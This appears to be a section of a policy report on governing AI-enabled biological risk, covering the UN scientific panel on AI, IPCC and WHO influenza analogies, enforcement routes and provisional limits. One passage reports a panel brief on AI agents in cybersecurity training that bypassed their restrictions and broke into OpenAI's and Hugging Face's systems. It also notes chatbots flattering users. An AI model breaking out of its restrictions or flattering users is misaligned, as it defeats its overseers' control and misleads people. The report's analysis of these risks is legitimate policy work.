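A boundary could both help and harm poorer countries. The panel considers them more exposed to misuse of AI because they have less capacity to respond, and a dangerous outbreak would probably hit weak health systems hardest. But they also benefit from models with public weights, which let a laboratory keep sensitive data in-house and which no supplier can withdraw. Developers in the global South have already adapted such models for crop forecasts and medical imaging. If a boundary limited the best biological models to accredited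 laboratories, an institute in Kampala might struggle to meet standards that people in Boston wrote for their own facilities. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. Scientists in those countries could first learn of the boundary when they were refused access to a model. A boundary would be easier to accept if it came with a benefit such as a free, supervised service for vetted scientists anywhere.

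### Who controls the text

The IPCC gains governments' consent by giving them a role in producing its reports. Governments help decide which questions its scientists will study, comment on drafts, and then approve the summary for policymakers line by line in a meeting with the authors. The scientists remain responsible for the evidence and the full report, and the summary has to stay consistent with that report. Because a government's own delegation has agreed to each sentence in the summary, its ministers can't easily dismiss one as foreign propaganda.

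The drawback is that one determined delegation can hold up a sentence for hours. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political.

Delegations would have much to disagree about in biology. Suppose scientists drafted the sentence "Publishing the weights of protein models makes their safeguards easy to remove." A country whose companies publish weights would want to add "in some circumstances", while one whose companies keep theirs private might ask for stronger wording. The agreed version would probably be blander than the draft, but it would have been accepted by all the governments that would later have to act on it.

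Members of the UN panel decide on their own text. Yoshua Bengio explained the procedure to the General Assembly on 19 June 2026, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). After the drafting ended, each member could read the whole report and either sign off on it or refuse. The panel would have recorded any refusal at the end of the report, but no single member could block publication, and nobody refused. This partly answers Tucker and colleagues' question about how the panel handles disagreement, although rejecting the whole report is an imprecise way to record doubts about one finding.

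Maria Ressa told the same meeting that the panel distinguishes interest from interference. Governments and companies may follow its work closely, but it limits who can attend its meetings and see its documents. As a result, no government tampered with the report, but none has agreed to any of its text.

Governments can still influence which questions the panel takes up. In the July report, the panel says it is ready to take on "new tasks as set by Member States". At the June meeting, the European Union suggested nine topics for thematic briefs, including the malicious use of AI by non-state actors, which would cover much of biological misuse. If governments from several regions made the same request, a brief on biology would have more standing than one the panel wrote on its own initiative, and the panel's members would still decide its conclusions.

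### Oweke's balance

Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before he joined the Council on Foreign Relations as a research fellow. Writing for the Council in June 2026, three weeks before the panel's report came out, he argued that any body linking science and policy has to balance two things.

An international expert body needs both political legitimacy and scientific credibility. Governments give political legitimacy to institutions that respond to their priorities, represent different kinds of country and understand the politics of making policy. Scientific credibility depends on rigorous methods and the freedom to report evidence that governments dislike. Too much government involvement damages that credibility, but policymakers find the results irrelevant if the scientists cut themselves off completely. Oweke thinks institutions that fail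 to balance the two lose authority and decline.

The panel leans heavily towards independence, so on Oweke's account its main danger is irrelevance. The July report doesn't support this, at least on the subjects developing countries care about most. It devotes a section to the argument that countries need the capacity to shape AI as well as access to it, which is close to what the developing countries' bloc has been asking for. A panel with members from every region can apparently pick up governments' concerns without a formal channel.

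Oweke also doubts whether the panel can stay independent of the technology industry, because four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. The UN list of members shows that they work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. The panel's text is reassuring on this point too. The panel wrote that, without independent testing, assurance of safety largely depends on "developer goodwill", which an AI company would be unlikely to say publicly.

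His point about rules is stronger. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of all member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and decisions. The governments that created the UN panel couldn't agree on such rules, so they passed a vague resolution and left the procedure open. In February, the British delegate asked the new members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports and handling disagreements. The sign-off procedure the panel worked out in Madrid has gone smoothly so far because nobody has refused to sign. A finding that open biological models from one country were unusually dangerous would be a much harder test of that procedure, and the country could correctly say that it had never agreed to it.

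The staffing also differs from what governments wanted. Oweke says they were unwilling to put the secretariat in Gill's office, which now coordinates it, and hoped to draw on a wider group of UN agencies.

Independence seems right for a body that only weighs evidence. But setting a hazard boundary also means judging how much vaccine research a society will give up to reduce a risk of uncertain size. Scientists have no special authority over that judgement, and governments that had no part in it would have good grounds to object.

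### Salvaggio's missing developers

Eryk Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel took a political position in trying to sound neutral, because its wording leaves out the people who build AI.

Salvaggio traces the problem through successive definitions of AI. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, described AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives" and as "designed to operate" with varying autonomy. It dropped both phrases in 2023. The European Union restored the reference to design in its 2024 AI Act. The UN panel left it out and described AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning objectives or who sets them. Salvaggio expects governments to repeat this omission in their own policies.

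He links the wording to Bengio's concern about AI that acts in ways its designers did not expect. He thinks that focusing on what a system can do draws attention away from who built it that way, and that this suits the industry.

Salvaggio is right about the definition, and the panel uses similar wording elsewhere in the report. For example, it writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", a habit of flattering users, as if the companies that trained them had played no part. But he overstates how much of the report is written this way. He quotes one sentence, that "the primary drivers of harm are design and deployment decisions", and says much of the rest undermines it. Yet the panel also calls AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable", asks for legal incentives for companies to develop safer systems, and notes that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside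 private firms".

His criticism holds up on biology. The panel's main statement on the subject is that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop bioengineered agents, with no mention of developers. The panel could have written that companies have released models that help novices answer virology questions, and that some developers have published the weights. A health ministry would then know whom to contact, and would see that developers chose the training data and what the models refuse, and could have chosen differently.

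The panel's 40 members would have found it harder to agree on naming companies, especially with four of them working for large technology firms. Naming them would also have annoyed the developers whose private test results the panel would like to see. A body that wants companies to follow its boundary will keep facing this difficulty, because it needs their cooperation but must also be able to criticise them in public.

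### Why a company would comply

According to the panel's figures, private companies built 91% of the notable AI models of 2025. These companies do not have to follow what a UN panel or an advisory board writes.

Companies might still want a common boundary. It would spare each company the work of writing its own, give them something to point to if a user did cause harm, and protect cautious developers from losing biologists to a rival whose model refuses less. These motives are fairly weak, especially for a company that is behind and wants users quickly. Most companies would need a push from somebody with money or legal power.

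**National law** would put the most pressure on developers. A parliament could require them to follow the international boundary, much as building codes refer to standards written by engineers. The boundary would have to be precise enough for a court to apply, and "increases transmissibility" is too vague. A regulator would also need staff who can test models. Legislators would have to decide what happens when the boundary changes. A law that adopts the list as it stands on one date would become outdated, but one that automatically adopts each new version would give the international body part of the country's lawmaking power, something Lovelace said the United States would not do.

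The United States could cooperate in part without endorsing a UN body. An executive order of June 2026 disclaims any licensing of AI models and sets up only a voluntary framework, under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access before release. But a federal testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its staff could add an internationally agreed biology test to the ones they run without mentioning its origin. Tanner and colleagues say it is unclear whether the new framework will be connected to the centre's testing.

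Enforcing the boundary through procurement would not require a new regulator. Governments, hospitals and universities buy a lot of AI, and they could refuse to buy from developers that ignore the boundary. Their contracts would have to cover a developer's public products as well as the version it sells to them, or the developer could make a special version just for those buyers. Small buyers would need to join together, since a developer is unlikely to retrain a model to keep one health ministry's business.

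American procurement policy currently works against a boundary that relies on government buyers. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026 on national security, Donald Trump ordered the government to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how it uses their products. A developer whose model refused virology questions from an army medical laboratory might lose its government contracts, depending on how officials interpret "repeatedly". Such a boundary would probably need separate terms for state laboratories, and other countries would notice the exception.

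Insurance would encourage a developer to follow the boundary only if the developer expected to pay for harm. An insurer could then make cover conditional on compliance, or charge compliant developers less. The panel says liability rules for AI agents need to settle who had control and who caused the harm, and in biology the cause would be very hard to prove. After an outbreak, investigators would have to show that somebody used a particular model and would have failed without it. Researchers can't yet establish the second point in a controlled trial, so a court would have little evidence. Insurers also have no history of losses from which to set a price, and a pandemic could bankrupt all of them at once, so they would probably exclude it. They could do more about laboratory accidents, which are smaller and leave better records.

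**Voluntary commitments** are the quickest route, and the companies' own thresholds are already an example. To turn these into a common boundary, the companies would have to agree on one text, report publicly on how they apply it, and let an outsider check. The precedents aren't encouraging. The G7 group of rich democracies has a reporting framework for AI developers called the Hiroshima AI Process, which it updated in May 2026. G7 leaders met AI executives over lunch at their summit in France in June 2026, but according to Tanner and colleagues the leaders' texts did not mention the framework. Voluntary commitments are also harder to keep when companies are competing hard, as AI companies are in 2026.

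The routes could still support one another. If three or four leading companies adopted the same biology test, a government could copy it into its contracts with little risk of receiving no bids, and legislators could later require it of companies that had not adopted it. By then the boundary would be accepted in the way the Australia Group's lists are, regardless of who had voted for the people who wrote it.

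A developer that publishes a biological model free of charge would escape most of this pressure. It sells nothing to governments, may have no insurance and has no paying customers. Its own government could still restrict it by law. The research funder that pays for its work, or a platform such as Hugging Face that hosts its files, could also restrict it if either had limits it was willing to enforce.

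## Speed of assessment and revision

A hazard boundary would fail if it described models that people had stopped using, even if every government and company accepted it. The UN panel's history roughly shows how quickly an international body can start work.

### From promise to first report

Governments promised to create the panel on 22 September 2024, when they adopted the Global Digital Compact. The table lists that date, Minkara's dates for the resolution and the members' appointment, the United Nations' date for the first meeting, and the date of the report's launch.

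| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Promise in the Global Digital Compact | 22 September 2024 | |
| Resolution creating the panel | 26 August 2025 | 338 |
| Appointment of the 40 members | 12 February 2026 | 170 |
| First meeting | 3 March 2026 | 19 |
| Preliminary report | 1 July 2026 | 120 |

The whole process took 647 days, or about 21 months. The panel's July report for the United Nations cites a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of software tasks AI can complete. At those rates, that length would have grown about 8-fold to 40-fold between the promise and the report.

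The estimate has since gone up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the evaluator METR, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, the rise over the full 21 months would have been about 60-fold. The rate may not have held throughout, so a longer-term average is probably safer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes an earlier METR figure of 131 days for the period since 2023, which gives a rise of about 30-fold.

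Governments and the Secretary-General's office spent 508 of the 647 days, nearly four-fifths, creating the panel before it had any members. The writing took about six weeks.

The UN won't have to repeat those 508 days for this panel, but a dedicated body would need a similar period. If governments promised one in December 2026 and worked at the same pace, its first report would appear in September 2028. That might be optimistic, since members of the Biological Weapons Convention have been discussing their advisory mechanism for four years without creating it.

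Some of the delay made the panel more legitimate. The 338 days of negotiation produced a resolution that every government could accept, and the next 170 days allowed for an open call for applicants. A later body could save time by starting with the same applicants, some of whom are presumably biologists.

### Why software is a weak guide to biology

The doubling times are for what METR calls a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a computer can score the results.

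When someone grows cells, the result may take days to appear and no program can score it. A beginner also has to notice that a dish looks wrong before asking anyone why. AI companies improve their models by letting them attempt problems and rewarding success, which is easiest when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

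In its latest tests, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

AI performance on biology tasks could still be improving exponentially from a lower starting point. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, including self-driving and operating ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential trends but very different task lengths. The rate of improvement in software is most likely to carry over to protein design, where a program can score many candidates before anyone makes them, and least likely to carry over to laboratory work.

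Even for software, a 40-fold rise in task length does not mean a 40-fold rise in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that the tenfold increase from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours. This probably doesn't distort the trend over the panel's period much, because the best models could already handle tasks of about an hour by March 2025.

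The rate of growth is also more reliable than the task lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but one plausible systematic error could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The calculation shows that AI changed a great deal in the 21 months governments spent setting up the panel. A health ministry can't use it to estimate how much more dangerous biology became in that time, and nobody has a comparable series of measurements for that danger.

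### Two months for a thematic brief

The panel can move much faster now that it exists. It published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026, about two months after the July breach of Hugging Face. The brief examines how AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests bypassed their restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, and what this implies for human control of more capable agents.

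OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed what happened, and METR had investigated independently, so much of the work was already done when the panel compared their accounts with existing research. The panel did not try to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, and it did not need governments or UN officials to approve the text.

The panel could produce a biology brief equally quickly only if someone gave it the facts. A developer that suspected a user of working on a pathogen might tell only the police or its own government. Investigators might then ask the developer, with good reason, to keep the matter confidential, and the panel would have nothing to assess.

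The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version", a UN label for a text issued before editing is finished. This got the findings to world leaders while they were in New York for the General Assembly's High-Level Week. The panel promised to post later versions at the same link and list the earlier ones below, so that readers can tell which version they have.

Most people may read only the first version. A minister who quotes a mistaken figure in September is unlikely to check for a correction in November. The publication of this brief shows small signs of haste. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), repeats a sentence within the same quotation, and the brief's web page gives its title in two forms.

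Those slips are harmless, but a biology brief could cause harm if it described a failed safeguard in too much detail, and a corrected version would not remove the copies people had already saved. The panel could skip copy-editing a biology brief, but a specialist would need to check it for information hazards before release.

The panel published a second brief two months after the first. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that it came out on 22 November, the day before Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. In the brief, the panel argues that countries can adapt openly available models or build narrow ones for local needs, and don't have to train the most advanced models themselves.

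The two months between briefs is shorter than any of the doubling times, but each brief covers only one subject. The panel still has to write the three briefs it planned in July, which would take until about May 2027 at the present pace, unless its working groups write several at once. A brief on biology would have to wait until those were done, and each update to it would have to wait for whatever other briefs were already planned.

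The annual report will not fill the gap, because the next one is not due until May 2027, ten months after the first. In that time, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete would grow roughly three- to sevenfold, depending on which doubling time is right.

### The IPCC and the International AI Safety Report

The IPCC's sixth assessment cycle ran from 2015 to 2023. Between full assessments, the IPCC writes special reports on narrower questions, which are its nearest equivalent to thematic briefs. Governments requested the best known of these, on global warming of 1.5°C, in December 2015, and the IPCC published it in October 2018.

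The special report therefore took 34 months, longer than it took to negotiate the UN panel, appoint its members and write its first report. The time went into making the text hard to dispute. The report cites more than 6,000 studies, and about 42,000 review comments were addressed before governments approved the summary line by line.

That pace is tolerable for climate science because the physics of carbon dioxide does not change during drafting. By the time an assessment of whether chatbots help novices in the laboratory appeared, developers would have replaced the models it covered several times. An AI panel could usefully have outsiders review a few central findings, as the IPCC does, without adopting the rest of the IPCC's procedure.

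The *International AI Safety Report* is closer to what biology needs. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in England in November 2023. Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024 and full reports in January 2025 and February 2026. Planning for the second full report lasted from February to July 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the team spent about as long planning as writing.

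A year was too long for readers to wait for new information, so the team also published two short updates, in October and November 2025. Each update covers only what has changed, so the team doesn't have to reconsider everything else. The UN panel has already relied on one of these updates as its only source on biological misuse.

Contributors to the 2026 edition who work on AI and biology include Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Nicole Wheeler, who briefed the scientists at the Trieste rehearsal. The report is weaker in its mandate. About 30 governments nominate advisers, who comment on drafts but can't veto them, and the secretariat is housed in a British government institute. A government that had no part in commissioning the report can ignore it more easily than a report from a panel that the General Assembly created.

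### How the WHO chooses influenza strains

Influenza viruses change constantly, so last year's vaccine may not work well against this year's virus. The World Health Organization therefore recommends vaccine strains twice a year, in February for the next northern winter and in September for the next southern one.

Laboratories in more than 120 countries test patients throughout the year and send a selection of viruses to a few specialist centres. Scientists at the centres check how well antibodies raised by existing vaccines recognise the new viruses. They then meet for several days, compare results and recommend which strains to put in the next vaccine. National regulators make the final choice and usually follow the advice. The scientists have to decide early because manufacturers need about six months to produce the doses.

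The WHO's process for choosing influenza vaccine strains combines biological expertise, wide acceptance and a fixed schedule better than any other arrangement in this field. The scientists choose before they can be certain which strains will circulate, and they are sometimes wrong. After their February 2014 choice, one type of influenza drifted away from the vaccine strain, and the vaccine Americans received the following winter cut the risk of seeing a doctor for flu by only about 19%. The WHO still kept to its schedule for the next selection.

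The schedule is also flexible. In February 2019 the scientists couldn't settle on one of the strains, so they announced the others on time and took another month to choose the last one.

Removing an item takes longer than replacing one. Laboratories last confirmed a naturally circulating virus from the B/Yamagata lineage in March 2020, but the WHO waited until September 2023 to advise manufacturers to drop it from their vaccines. Six regular meetings passed in between. Something similar could happen with a list of dangerous data or capabilities, because people are rarely blamed for leaving an unnecessary item on the list.

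### What AI and biology lack

Laboratories send the influenza scientists a steady supply of viruses, and everyone agrees how to test them. AI developers decide for themselves which biological test results to share, and two companies' results may not be comparable. An international body on AI and biology could therefore meet every February and September, as the influenza scientists do, and still have little evidence to discuss.

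Even influenza laboratories have sometimes withheld samples. Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu in 2007 because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. Governments settled the wider dispute in 2011 with an agreement that links the sharing of potential pandemic strains to access to vaccines and funding. A body on AI and biology might need a similar bargain, such as giving developers who share test results a say in how the tests work.

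Manufacturers also want the influenza advice, because a company gains little from choosing a different strain and its regulator expects the recommended one. The February deadline works because every vaccine maker has to start production at about the same time. AI developers, by contrast, release models on their own timetables, and a developer may gain customers by having a looser boundary than its rivals.

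Each winter, doctors count how many vaccinated people fall ill, so the scientists learn within months how good their choice was. The success of a hazard boundary can't be measured this way. If nobody uses AI to start an outbreak in 2027, the boundary may have worked, or nobody may have tried. Vaccine researchers who lost a model's help would notice the loss immediately, though, so a body that relied on visible results would probably loosen its limits too much.

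A new body would also lack the network's long history. The network, which the WHO started in 1952, can work with data only two weeks old and keep its meetings short because its laboratories and habits of cooperation developed over seventy years.

Computer-based tests are the part of the influenza system that could be reproduced soonest for AI. METR typically needs at least one to two weeks to run a model through its software tasks. A laboratory with a fixed set of biological questions and harmless proxy tasks might test a model about as quickly, in time for a scheduled meeting. Trials with people are much slower, as the six-month wait for Active Site's results showed.

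### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time it exists, it may be too late to act on it. The UN panel calls this the "evidence dilemma", a phrase Bengio's team had used in the *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, had already argued in 1980 that a technology is easiest to control before people know its effects, and that by the time they do, they depend on it too much to change it easily.

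In biology, waiting for good evidence could mean waiting for an attack, or at least for a trial in which AI clearly helped beginners make something dangerous. By then developers might have published the weights of several models with the same ability, and nobody could recall the copies. Acting early can also cause irreversible harm. If a limit on viral data delays a vaccine by six months, people could die waiting for it, and the danger that prompted the limit could turn out not to have existed.

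The panel considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". One of its answers is to keep measuring how models behave after release, using anonymised usage patterns and incident reports. This would help with chatbots that run on a company's servers, but much less with downloaded biological AI models, because their developers can't see how they are used.

### Boundaries with an expiry date

Governments could also commit to less in their first decision by adopting a provisional boundary for a fixed period. The people who set it would state which evidence they relied on and what new evidence would change their minds.

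Three developers handled the virus mutation study in three different ways. An expert body might advise developers of open models to leave new data of that kind out of training for 12 months. Meanwhile, researchers in a secure laboratory would train two versions of a small protein model, one with the data and one without, and compare how well they predicted which harmless test viruses escape antibodies. The limit would end if the data made little difference, while a large difference would give the body a much better case for renewing it.

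The body would still have to act before it knew enough, but a mistaken limit would hold back research for one year instead of ten. A government unsure about the risk might accept a one-year restriction even if it would refuse a permanent one. The deadline would also give somebody a reason to fund the experiment.

Past pauses in virology suggest that temporary limits tend to last. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day halt to work that could make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals, but the halt lasted a year. In October 2014 the US government paused funding, with no fixed end date, for some experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It didn't lift the pause until December 2017. Officials let some projects resume earlier, but other scientists waited three years without knowing when they could continue.

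An expiry date is useful only if new evidence can arrive before it. Six months might be enough for a risk threshold that depends on computer-based tests. It would be too short for one that depends on laboratory trials, unless researchers published much faster than Active Site did or had a new trial under way every six months, as the GovAI paper proposes. Data filters need an even longer period because a developer can't restore the missing data without further training.

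The rules also have to specify whether the limit lapses or continues if the date passes without a decision. Either default would let some governments get the outcome they prefer by delaying the meeting. The better default probably depends on whether developers can undo a release. For a chatbot on a company's servers, the limit could lapse, because the company can restore a refusal within days. For open weights, it would be safer to extend the limit once, for a fixed period, because a developer could irreversibly publish a model during a gap of even a week.
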